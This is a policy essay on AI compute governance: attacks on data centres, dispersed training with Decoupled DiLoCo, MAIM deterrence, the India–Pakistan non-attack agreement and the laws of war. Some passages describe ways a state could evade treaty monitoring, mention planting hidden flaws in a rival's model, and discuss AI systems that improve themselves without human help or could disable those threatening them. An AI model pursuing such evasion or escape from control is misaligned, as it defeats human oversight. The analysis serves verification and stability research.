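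In the original DiLoCo, every site still had to wait for the slowest, and losing one site could stop the whole run. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They divided the model into 24 pieces. A central program collects one piece at a time from whichever groups of chips are ready, merges their versions and sends the result back. Groups that have processed more data get more weight in the merge. The program can continue with only one group reporting, though it waits briefly for others if there is time. A group that drops out can catch up and rejoin later.

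*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) tests its training method with simulated breakdowns, as if 1.2 million chips each failed about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds. With the chips in eight groups, the system spent 88 percent of its capacity on useful work, compared with 58 percent for the best conventional method. The finished models did about equally well on standard tests. The paper also describes a real run that trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

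These models are small. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. The largest failure test trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^22 operations. That is 3 percent of the draft treaty's limit and about 1/17,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. Conventional methods have linked distant sites to train larger models. NVIDIA split the training of a 340-billion-weight model between two data centres about 1,000 km apart, with about 1,500 chips in each, and kept over 96 percent of the speed it reached at a single site.

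If the new method works for frontier models, attacks will delay training much less. In the earlier example, losing the main site on day 60 of a 90-day run cost the developer 120 days. If five equal sites had shared the run and the enemy had destroyed one, the other four could have finished the remaining 30 days' work in 37.5 days, a delay of about a week. An enemy could do more harm by hitting several sites at once or by attacking the computers that merge the pieces. Those computers use ordinary processors, so the owner could cheaply keep a spare set elsewhere.

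### What dispersal costs

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run, larger than any today, spread across 23 American sites next to gas power plants with spare capacity. The run would use conventional training, with rounds of about five seconds, and allow a quarter of a second for each exchange of data between sites. Light would take only 24 milliseconds to travel through the 4,800 km of fibre connecting the sites, so the main difficulty is the volume of data. Each link would have to carry 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable.

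Even so, the network would add only about $410 million, or less than 1 percent, to the cost of building the data centres, and training would take at most 5 percent longer. If ten attacks each had an 80 percent chance of success, a developer with 23 equal sites could expect to keep 65 percent of its compute, compared with almost none at a single site. The estimate leaves out the extra staff, permits and guards that 23 sites would need, as well as air defence, which is easier to provide for one site.

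Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, because one site is simpler to run and suits any future training method. Above 10 GW, it expects them to spread out. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are already developing networks to join distant sites. Some dispersal will therefore happen for commercial reasons, whatever governments think about the risk of attack. A treaty that required a state to gather its compute into very few sites might face commercial as well as military opposition.

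The benefits of dispersal shrink as the number of sites grows. Dividing the Emirates' 5 GW among 50 sites of 100 MW would preserve an expected 84 percent of it against the same ten attacks, and dividing it among 500 sites of 10 MW would preserve 98 percent. Gaining those last 14 percentage points would make inspection much harder, because inspectors would have 450 more sites to visit, each near the size at which data centres start to be missed in satellite images. A state that only wants protection has little reason to go that far, so a rival could reasonably be suspicious of one that did.

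### What inspectors could still see

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think governments could still track training spread over several sites. Only about a dozen companies own enough chips for a frontier model, their purchases leave records, and each site would still be large. Laying fibre between sites also requires large construction projects that are easy to notice. DriveNets (2026), for example, announced a link between two clusters 52 miles apart that carries 111,200 gigabits per second.

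Newer training methods undermine the argument about fibre. In simulated runs across eight data centres, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Traffic grows with the size of the model, but a model a hundred times larger would need about 84 gigabits per second if its rounds took equally long. That is less than a thousandth of the DriveNets link's capacity, and a developer could rent it on existing cables without any digging.

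These methods do not reduce electricity use, so power remains the better clue. Scher and Thiergart put the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. Split evenly, that is 13 MW at each of ten sites, which satellites would probably still detect, or 1.3 MW at each of a hundred. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, the program found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that. This is a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so in three years a 10 MW site could hold about four times as much compute as now.

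*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link a few of their own data centres from communities that train models over the internet. The companies would be fairly easy to inspect. The communities are far smaller, but they could cause more trouble for a treaty with a low compute limit. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest internet-based runs had used up to 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of a frontier run but more than half of the draft treaty's limit. The largest active network it found could pass that limit in about 13 days.

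A cheat could also combine clusters that are too small for the treaty to monitor. One cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, but eight working together would need about 90 days. Their 128 chips would be worth about $4 million at 2025 prices. Results might be worse than at one site, since Epoch AI cites evidence that splitting a run eight ways with DiLoCo was like losing a third of the compute, although the 2026 tests found little difference for an eight-way split. Either way, a limit of 16 chips per cluster does not by itself stop anyone from exceeding the treaty's training limit.

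Barnett says states could respond by lowering the size limit, capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such training produces. A memory cap would work against DiLoCo because every site has to hold a complete copy of the model. It would work less well against methods that split the model itself between machines. The company Pluralis has used such methods to train a model with 8 billion weights. A skilled cheat might also disguise the traffic.

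### Running models

Copies of a finished model can answer different users without exchanging data, so a developer could put copies in hundreds of places and lose very little service if an enemy destroyed ten of them. A state could protect the AI that its hospitals, banks and armed forces use every day in this way, while keeping training at a few large declared sites. The smaller sites would need enough chips to handle demand, and those chips would be idle or doing less urgent work in peacetime.

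Small sites for running models can also help to train them, which makes inspection harder. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Producing the attempts takes most of the computation, and it is the same kind of computation as answering users. In one reinforcement learning project, INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines over the internet, and the machines that produced the attempts used four times as much compute as those that adjusted the weights.

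Inspectors who classed small sites as harmless because they only ran models could miss a large part of a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart proposed slow network links to keep such sites from training, and these would give some protection. The attempts that the sites send back are mostly text and would pass through easily, but each site also needs regular copies of the updated model. Sending a one-terabyte model takes over two hours at one gigabit per second, and much longer on a slower link.

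Barnett notes that if a developer has already trained a dangerous model, a government would have to find and monitor every cluster capable of running it, however small. That would mean reversing the dispersal that had made everyday services safer from attack.

### Hidden sites

Hiding protects a site only until an enemy finds it. An undiscovered data centre needs no air defences, but once found, a thin-walled building in an industrial park is easier to destroy than a declared site with guards and concrete. Syria's reactor had this weakness. A state might both hide and harden its sites, as China tried to do in the Third Front, but digging takes years and makes discovery more likely.

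Small sites are easiest to hide. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but normally needs large cooling towers, which few American buildings of that size have. A cluster of 100 fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioners. If a state works hard to hide its compute, other states cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. A large site would also need a concealed power source. Scher and Thiergart point out that some aircraft carrier reactors produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s.

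Hiding a site that large on the seabed would be expensive. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* estimates that the site would need 75 to 100 sealed steel pods, each with about 2 MW of equipment, spread over 2 to 9 hectares. The sea would usually disperse the heat too well for satellites to detect it, and an underwater microphone would have to be within about 5 to 20 km to pick up the sound.

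Repairs would be the biggest problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have a fault every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a part and putting it back. Decoupled DiLoCo would make faults less serious, because the other pods could keep training when one failed, but the broken chips would still need repair.

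The study therefore predicts that a cheating state would prefer a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where staff can walk in and make repairs. Deliveries to a factory attract little attention, and methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish an underground data centre from an ordinary tunnel.

A hidden site is also open to sabotage that its owner would find hard to respond to. The study cites the 2022 explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines. Investigators established that the explosions were deliberate but had great difficulty showing who was responsible. The owner of a secret data centre also could not complain about an attack without admitting that the site existed.

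## Whether exposure to attack can deter a breakout

A state that disperses, hardens or hides its data centres treats their exposure as a weakness. Some strategists think exposure could also keep the peace. If two rivals can each disable the other's most dangerous AI projects, neither has much reason to start such a project.

The best-known argument that exposure to attack can deter a breakout comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and a state that alone had it might be able to disarm all the others. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage a state's superintelligence project before it succeeds, and a state that foresees this should hold back.

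Sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would first spy on its rival to learn what it was building. It could then secretly tamper with training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres, and then bomb the data centres or their power supply. The most severe step is wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the rival chances to back down.

Hendrycks and colleagues also advise governments to put large data centres in remote areas. They compare this to "city avoidance", the nuclear powers' practice of keeping missile silos away from large populations. An attack on a remote site would kill fewer people and might be less likely to start a wider war.

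Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. Rivals may sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone advises it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) therefore argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Hendrycks and Khoja call the attacks preemption, but most would be preventive by the definitions used here.

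### Denial and punishment

A state can deter a rival's project by denial, which means convincing the rival that the project will fail, or by punishment, which means making the rival worse off even if the project succeeds. Scher and colleagues rely on denial in Article V of their draft treaty, because a state that expects others to disable its consolidated chips has less to gain from a breakout. Under the treaty, other states would try diplomacy and sanctions before disrupting a project by other means.

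In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the research organisation RAND doubted that the threat of sabotage alone would deter a breakout. They argued that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage.

A simple calculation shows when this objection holds. Suppose success is worth *G* to the project's owner, finishing the project costs *C*, and rivals have a chance *q* of stopping it. The owner should give up only if

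(1 − *q*)*G* < *C*, or *q* > 1 − *C*/*G*

If success is worth 100 and finishing costs 20, rivals need more than an 80 percent chance of stopping the project to deter it. If success is worth 1,000, they need more than 98 percent. Sabotage therefore has to be more reliable as the value of success rises, which is awkward for MAIM because it assumes that the winner of the race would gain an overwhelming advantage.

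David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, reached a similar conclusion without the algebra in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He expects rivals would have to add punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. In the example, if the owner also lost 1,000 whenever rivals stopped the project, a 49 percent chance of stopping it would be enough to deter the owner. But punishment on that scale could start a major war. Abecassis adds that leaders are often risk-averse, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even when the expected payoff favors gambling.

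Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. It might choose less alarming methods, and if it refused to negotiate, others would learn something about its intentions. These benefits are worthwhile, but they would slow a race rather than deter one.

### Seeing the project in time

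Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. Abecassis objects that this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. It may also have no clear starting point, because companies automate their research gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, the recursion would take months or years.

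They also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems keen to test the limit. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice a cyberattack that blacked out a country, whereas a rival might not notice a research programme crossing even a well-defined line.

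*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how observation could fail. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack needlessly. Spying may also make matters worse, because an agent who can monitor a project can often steal from it too. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point lists the difficulty of seeing the critical threshold among the first limits of the analogy with nuclear deterrence.

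In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, published in early 2026, Michael Mazarr expects AI to advance through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. If so, a rival would never see an obvious moment to attack, but it would also have less reason to, since no single step would bring total dominance. The case for MAIM is strongest if progress is fast enough to be decisive but slow enough for rivals to see it coming.

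Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could demand them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis finds this circular, because the state is supposed to make the threat in response to something it cannot see without inspections. The draft treaty partly avoids this problem because states would admit inspectors first, and the red line would be a number of operations on declared chips.

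Abecassis would prefer to draw the line even earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. Under such a rule, a large cluster alone could justify an attack. States required to gather their chips for inspection would then need a clear exemption for monitored sites, because meeting that requirement would otherwise break the rule.

### How much time an attack would buy

Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it sets the rival back by at least six months. Abecassis thinks most methods would not stop a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In simulated crises Abecassis has seen, players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's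 AI projects. They slowed each other down, but he had not yet seen one side stop the other. He admits the sample is small.

Bombing has a similar problem. Mazarr repeats RAND's argument that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This is a good objection to attacking a whole national industry, but a single developer with most of its compute at one or two sites is easier to hit. However, if the project mattered enough, the government could take chips from other companies and give them to the damaged one. The attacker would then need to disable much of the industry.

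Hendrycks and Khoja consider the supply chain for AI chips so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. That could prevent the victim of an attack from replacing its losses. But the most important supplier for the United States is in Taiwan, so blocking the supply could cause a far larger confrontation than a raid on a few buildings. Blocking it would also have little effect on chips already in the country.

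Delaney suggests that an attacker might not have to destroy anything. It could make a rival afraid to use its own model for military work by planting hidden flaws in the model, or just by claiming to have done so. A far more destructive option is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which could damage electronics across a continent and set AI back by years. It would also disrupt hospitals, water supplies and everything else that needs electricity.

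### Whether the threat is believable

The lower steps of the ladder are easy to believe because, as Hendrycks and Khoja note, intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and cyber units prepare to disrupt it. The higher steps, which matter most if sabotage causes only short delays, are harder to believe. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" and followed them with little action, so the United States might assume a Chinese threat was a bluff. He adds that physical attacks on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside normal peacetime behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

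Schelling described a way to make such threats more believable. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* retells Schelling's story of two enemies in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, because both would burn. But each can act in ways that make an accidental fire more likely, and the other may give in to reduce the risk. Repeated sabotage could put pressure on a rival in the same way, but only by actually making war more likely.

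Barnett also worries that leaders might be unwilling to commit to using force. He thinks they would be more willing if they had been worried enough to restrain their own AI development. That makes the threat more credible under a treaty than in a race, where a government that bombs a rival's project while continuing its own looks less like it is enforcing rules.

Others expect a deal to come suddenly, after a disaster. In an October 2026 interview by Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, the AI security consultants Jeremie and Edouard Harris urged the United States to have enforcement tools ready for that moment. Jeremie Harris said the technology to confirm that China had stopped did not yet exist. A government with enforcement tools but without that technology could threaten to punish cheating before it could reliably detect it.

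Delaney gives a rough probability for each step of the argument, with China as the potential saboteur. He puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at 70 percent. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did so, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent. These figures are personal judgements, and Delaney says that the second depends partly on the third, because China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

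### Whether the target stays exposed

A state threatened with bombing has an obvious reason to disperse its data centres or move them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, and that protecting them would be so slow and expensive that the state would fall behind in the race. If it did so anyway while refusing talks, they think its rivals would have ample proof of hostile intentions.

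That last argument is weaker after the attacks of 2026, which gave the Emirates and other owners of data centres an ordinary reason to protect them. A rival that treated every bunker as evidence of a race to superintelligence would often be wrong. Companies will also remove some of the exposure to attack as they disperse their data centres for commercial reasons.

A treaty could at least make dispersal visible. Article V would forbid states to break up or conceal clusters to escape monitoring, so an unexplained move would be a warning sign. But a state that complied would have to leave its clusters exposed to attack by other enemies too, including ones that had never joined the treaty.

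RAND's analysts have moved towards the opposite policy. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden parts of its AI infrastructure, and to pledge not to attack China's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours a more resilient AI industry, along with defences against any new weapons a rival's AI makes possible. Both proposals aim to make an attack pointless. But a verification regime has to rule out concealed data centres, so the United States could not follow all of Mazarr's advice and also join the draft treaty.

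### Keeping retaliation limited

An attack meant only to stop a training run could still start a war. Delaney expects China to fear fierce retaliation for any strike on American soil, especially if the United States had promised it in advance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the government make such promises, committing itself to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if anyone attacks American AI infrastructure. The more convincing those promises are, the less any rival can rely on sabotage to hold the United States back.

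Delaney's main reason for expecting restraint is that most Americans would care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. If China also agreed to limit its projects, the United States could accept a slowdown without looking defeated. The danger is greater if the two countries are already fighting. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war, and Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish in such a war.

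According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a victim of sabotage might not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the prospect of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. That is true of a state deciding whether to start a project. But once sabotage begins, a victim that mistakes it for an equipment fault will make repairs and carry on, and one that blames the wrong country may retaliate against that country.

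Building data centres far from cities is meant to reduce deaths in an attack and so limit retaliation. Scher and colleagues chose not to require this because they think states could probably shut down data centres without much collateral damage, and because many existing ones are near cities. They add that another treaty might treat large data centres as military facilities.

Distance also protects people only from the explosion. The strikes on Yandex's data centres, for example, disrupted glucose monitoring for people with diabetes. Attacking a remote site that runs hospital systems could do more harm than attacking a suburban one that only trains models. Delaney's version of the advice is better because he would also keep these data centres separate from critical civilian and military infrastructure.

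### What nuclear deterrence protects

Nuclear deterrence leaves cities exposed and protects the weapons that would avenge them. With compute, the roles change.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What stays exposed | Cities | Data centres that could train a decisive AI system |
| What has to survive | Missiles and bombers that can strike back | Missiles, spies and hackers that can disable data centres |
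| What brings on the attack | A nuclear attack by the other side | Signs that a rival's project is near success |
| What the attack is for | Punishment | Stopping or delaying the project |

The most important difference between threatening a data centre and threatening a city is that the data centre might produce an AI system that disables the missiles and hackers threatening it. Mazarr and his colleagues saw this as a fatal flaw, because a state that finished its project fast enough could prevent the attack. Its rival therefore has a deadline for attacking, which is uncertain and may already have passed. Nuclear powers with secure submarines have no such deadline and can wait.

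Exposed compute also gives its owner a reason to attack the missiles or cyber units that threaten it. A conflict over compute could then become an attempt to disarm the other side.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses part of the contrast as a formula. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs *I* to carry out and has a chance π of destroying the other side's arsenal. If it fails, retaliation does damage *D*. The strike is worthwhile only if success would be worth more than

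*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile for any prize above about 122. At 10 percent, the prize must exceed 9,100. Secure weapons lower the chance of success, so they make a first strike unattractive even when the prize is huge. The paper argues that nothing comparable restrains a race to build human-level general AI, because the winner would dominate the loser completely and not have to fear retaliation.

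Delaney is less sure that AI could remove the threat of retaliation. States can keep nuclear command systems off any outside network, and an attack that disabled most of an arsenal might still leave dozens of warheads. If he is right, a state that falls behind in AI keeps its most important protection and has less reason to bomb data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja find comparisons with nuclear deterrence unhelpful because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. But a state planning to strike a data centre still has to consider whether the target would retaliate.

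### Two states with three sites each

Suppose North and South each have three equal data centres, all declared. North's intelligence agency reports that South is a month from completing an AI system that would give it a decisive military advantage. Past reports like this have been right half the time. If this one is right and North does nothing, North loses 100.

North can fire two missiles at each of South's three sites, and each missile has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. North therefore has an 88 percent chance of destroying all three sites, which we assume is necessary to stop the project. South would retaliate, starting with North's data centres. North would lose 60 from retaliation if South's sites are in cities, 40 if they are near small towns and 25 if they are remote, because an attack that kills more people provokes a harsher response.

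If North assigns probability *p* to the report being true, it gains by attacking when 88*p* is greater than its loss from retaliation. For an attack to be worthwhile, North therefore needs to be 68 percent sure of the report if the sites are in cities, 45 percent sure if they are near towns and 28 percent sure if they are remote.

Now suppose North can send inspectors, who never raise a false alarm but sometimes miss a violation. If they find nothing, the chance that the report is right falls from 50 percent to 33 percent for inspectors who catch half of all violations, and to 9 percent for inspectors who catch 90 percent. If they find a violation, North is certain that South is cheating. The table shows the chance that North attacks after the report, first if South is honest and then if it is cheating.

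| Inspectors' chance of catching a violation | Sites in cities | Sites near towns | Remote sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspectors | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 50 percent | 0% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 100% / 100% |
| 90 percent | 0% / 90% | 0% / 90% | 0% / 90% |

Without inspectors, North treats an honest South and a cheating South the same way, so its threat gives South no reason to be honest. With good inspections, North is 90 percentage points more likely to attack a cheating South than an honest one. Remote siting doesn't affect the outcome when inspections are good, but it is harmful when they are mediocre, because North has less to lose from an attack and will risk one even after a clean report. If an attack happened anyway, fewer people would die at a remote site.

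Warning time determines which row applies. If inspectors need two weeks and North has three days, it has to decide as though it had no inspectors. A month's warning would give the inspectors time to finish and let North try something milder first, such as cutting the sites' power while they work. But South could also use the month to copy its partly trained model to smaller sites. If that left an attack with only a 50 percent chance of stopping the project, North would need to be 80 percent sure before attacking sites near towns, and attacking sites in cities would never be worthwhile.

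Even with good inspections and a month's warning, North might not deter South. North would catch and stop a cheating South about 80 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.88). If success is worth 100 to South and finishing costs 20, South roughly breaks even by cheating. If success is worth 1,000, South gains about 184 on average, and the attack would have to do South about 230 more in harm to cancel that gain.

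A clean inspection report from the three known sites would do little to reassure North if South could build its decisive system through permitted work or at an undeclared fourth site.

North's own data centres also deter it from attacking, since South can destroy them in return. A third state with no large data centres would lose less. If it lost 25 instead of 40 from retaliation, it would attack sites near towns when only 28 percent sure. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has little hope of competing. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in Russia's position might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

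## Arrangements meant to keep sites both open and safe

North and South might avoid their war if South's inspected sites had some protection from attack, or if North could stop a forbidden training run without missiles. The parties could promise not to attack listed sites, bring in foreign owners or inspectors, fit chips with off-switches, or limit what inspectors see. Each arrangement has to be judged on how much it lets a rival learn about compliance and how much it weakens the incentive to strike, and few do well on both.

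### The India–Pakistan agreement

Every January since 1992, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear sites that they have promised not to attack. The promise grew out of the Osirak raid, which made Pakistan fear an Indian attack on its enrichment plants. In 1983 a senior Pakistani nuclear official warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond to such a raid by bombing nuclear facilities in Mumbai, according to *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024). The two countries' leaders publicly promised restraint in 1985, and their governments signed the agreement on 31 December 1988.

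The India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement requires each country to refrain from any action "aimed at" damaging the other's nuclear installations, and every 1 January to send the other the latitude and longitude of its own installations (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, 1988). It covers reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material, but not missile bases or command posts (India TV, *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations amid strained ties*).

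The agreement adds almost nothing to verification. During the negotiations Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts, but India suspected it would lead to mutual inspections, and Pakistan dropped the proposal. Mehmood thinks the agreement lets each government leave out of its list any site it wants to keep secret. The text could be read more strictly, but neither government has publicly accused the other of submitting an incomplete list.

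The coordinates are also vague. In the 1999 lists, the only public ones, both countries gave degrees and minutes but no seconds. Mehmood calculates that each site could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 3 to 6 km. The larger circle covers 113 square kilometres. Coordinates this rough are precise enough to tell pilots where not to bomb but not to aim a missile.

A compute agreement could not work this way by itself, because a cheating state would list its compliant sites and omit the others. But negotiators could combine a full register with a pledge not to attack the sites that inspectors can visit. States would then have a reason to declare their clusters, since the pledge would protect only declared ones. The pledge would need an exception for sites where a state is caught cheating, and a rival could abuse that exception unless inspectors had to confirm the cheating first.

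It is hard to tell how much the agreement has reduced the risk of attack. Mehmood credits it with letting both armies relax the air defences around their nuclear sites, and presumes that they program their weapons to avoid the listed coordinates. Outsiders can't check this because war plans are secret. Both countries could also retaliate in kind, which might have been enough to restrain them without the agreement.

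India proposed extending the agreement to cities and economic targets in 1994 and again in 1998. Pakistan refused, partly because it has weaker conventional forces and relies on threats to such targets to deter an Indian invasion. A country that was behind in AI might refuse to agree not to attack its rival's data centres for the same reason, especially if it accepted the argument for MAIM. *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) attributes the agreement's long life partly to its narrow aims and warns against adding new ones.

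### The fighting of May 2025

India and Pakistan fought from 7 to 10 May 2025. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* calls the conflict their most serious military crisis in decades. India struck air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, according to a report by the Swedish research institute SIPRI, quoted in Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan*. The agreement does not protect such bases.

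Rumours spread that India had also hit Kirana Hills near Sargodha, an area with links to Pakistan's nuclear programme. An Indian air marshal denied it at the time. Chatham House's *India–Pakistan ceasefire remains shaky, with relations unlikely to return to status quo* reports that both governments denied an Indian strike on a nuclear storage site.

In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, who had been India's top military officer during the fighting, gave a different account. He said India had sent many loitering munitions, drones that circle while they search for a target, to find radars around Sargodha. A drone that finds nothing in about two hours comes down somewhere, and the Hindustan Times' *India didn't target Pakistan's Kirana Hills; loitering munition hit it inadvertently* quotes him as saying that one "must have come and hit one of those hills". He seems to have inferred this rather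 than relied on a record of the strike. The IAEA had found no radiation leak in Pakistan, but The Tribune's *Former CDS’s Kirana Hills remarks raise questions on India’s Operation Sindoor* notes that a drone could have hit the hills without causing one.

If Chauhan is right, India probably did not break the agreement, which prohibits only actions "aimed at" damaging a nuclear site. Outsiders also don't know whether Pakistan had listed Kirana Hills. Diplomats still completed the 35th exchange of lists on 1 January 2026, while relations were otherwise frozen, according to Mint's *India, Pakistan exchange lists of nuclear installations, prisoners under bilateral pacts*.

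The episode supports the modest conclusion that two enemies can fight for four days without, as far as anyone knows, deliberately attacking each other's listed sites. It also shows that a pledge gives little protection against weapons that nobody is steering when they land. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi, quoted in NDTV's *Explained*, values such arrangements but warns that other regions cannot simply copy them.

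### What the law says about nuclear sites

International law treats the decision to use force separately from the choice of targets once fighting has started. The UN Charter governs the decision to use force, which it prohibits except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. A preventive strike on a training site in peacetime would therefore be very hard to justify, whatever the site was doing.

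In Resolution 487, adopted unanimously in June 1981, the Security Council strongly condemned Israel's raid on Osirak as a violation of the UN Charter. The Council called the raid a serious threat to the whole system of nuclear inspections and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions.

The IAEA's member states went further, resolving in 1985 that any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the UN Charter. In 1987, according to Akhtar and Neog, they noted that an international agreement on the subject was urgent. In 1990 they added that an attack on an inspected facility would require the Security Council to act immediately. But diplomats never finished a worldwide treaty against such attacks. In June 2025 the United States, which had voted for Resolution 487, joined Israel in bombing inspected plants in Iran. The Security Council could not have punished the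 United States, which has a veto there.

Once a war has begun, the main rules on targets come from the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states have ratified the protocol. The United States, Iran, Israel, India and Pakistan have not, although customary law binds them to many of the same rules.

Article 56 gives special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. The ICRC's *Works and installations containing dangerous forces* explains that armed forces may not attack one of these, even if it is a military objective, when the attack could release floodwater, radiation or other dangerous forces that would kill many civilians. Reprisals against them are also illegal. But a nuclear power station can lose its protection if its electricity gives "regular, significant and direct support"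 to military operations. Völkerrechtsblog's *From Iran to Zaporizhzhia* (2026) criticises that exception as too elastic. It also points out that Article 56 omits research reactors and most other nuclear sites, which would include enrichment plants.

Data centres fall outside Article 56 too, since bombing one releases nothing comparable. An attacker might even use the article's exception to justify striking a nuclear power station that supplied a data centre running military AI, by arguing that the station directly supported military operations.

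### When a data centre is a military objective

Ordinary data centres have only the general protection of Article 52. Under that article, a building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies both tests to computing. A data centre that processes battlefield intelligence or runs military AI would meet them. A company's contract with an army is not enough, and neither is a site's past use to train a model that soldiers now use elsewhere, because the building itself has to be doing military work or be about to do it.

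On this reading, a frontier training site would become a lawful target during a war if the owner's armed forces were using it to train or update their own systems. It is not a lawful target merely because its next model might be militarily useful.

An attacker that is unsure whether a site is military should treat it as civilian. Inspections could therefore strengthen or weaken a site's legal protection. A report that a hall ran only civilian work would make an attack harder to justify, while a report of military work would give an enemy the evidence it had lacked.

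Iranian state television said Iran had struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf to identify their role in supporting enemy forces. Just Security answers that an attacker must establish a site's role before bombing it. The security researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the sites were very likely purely civilian and the strikes therefore unlawful. Just Security is more cautious because too little is publicly known about who used the buildings. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that data centres should not be lawful targets, but says that states and operators must take precautions so that they do not become lawful targets.

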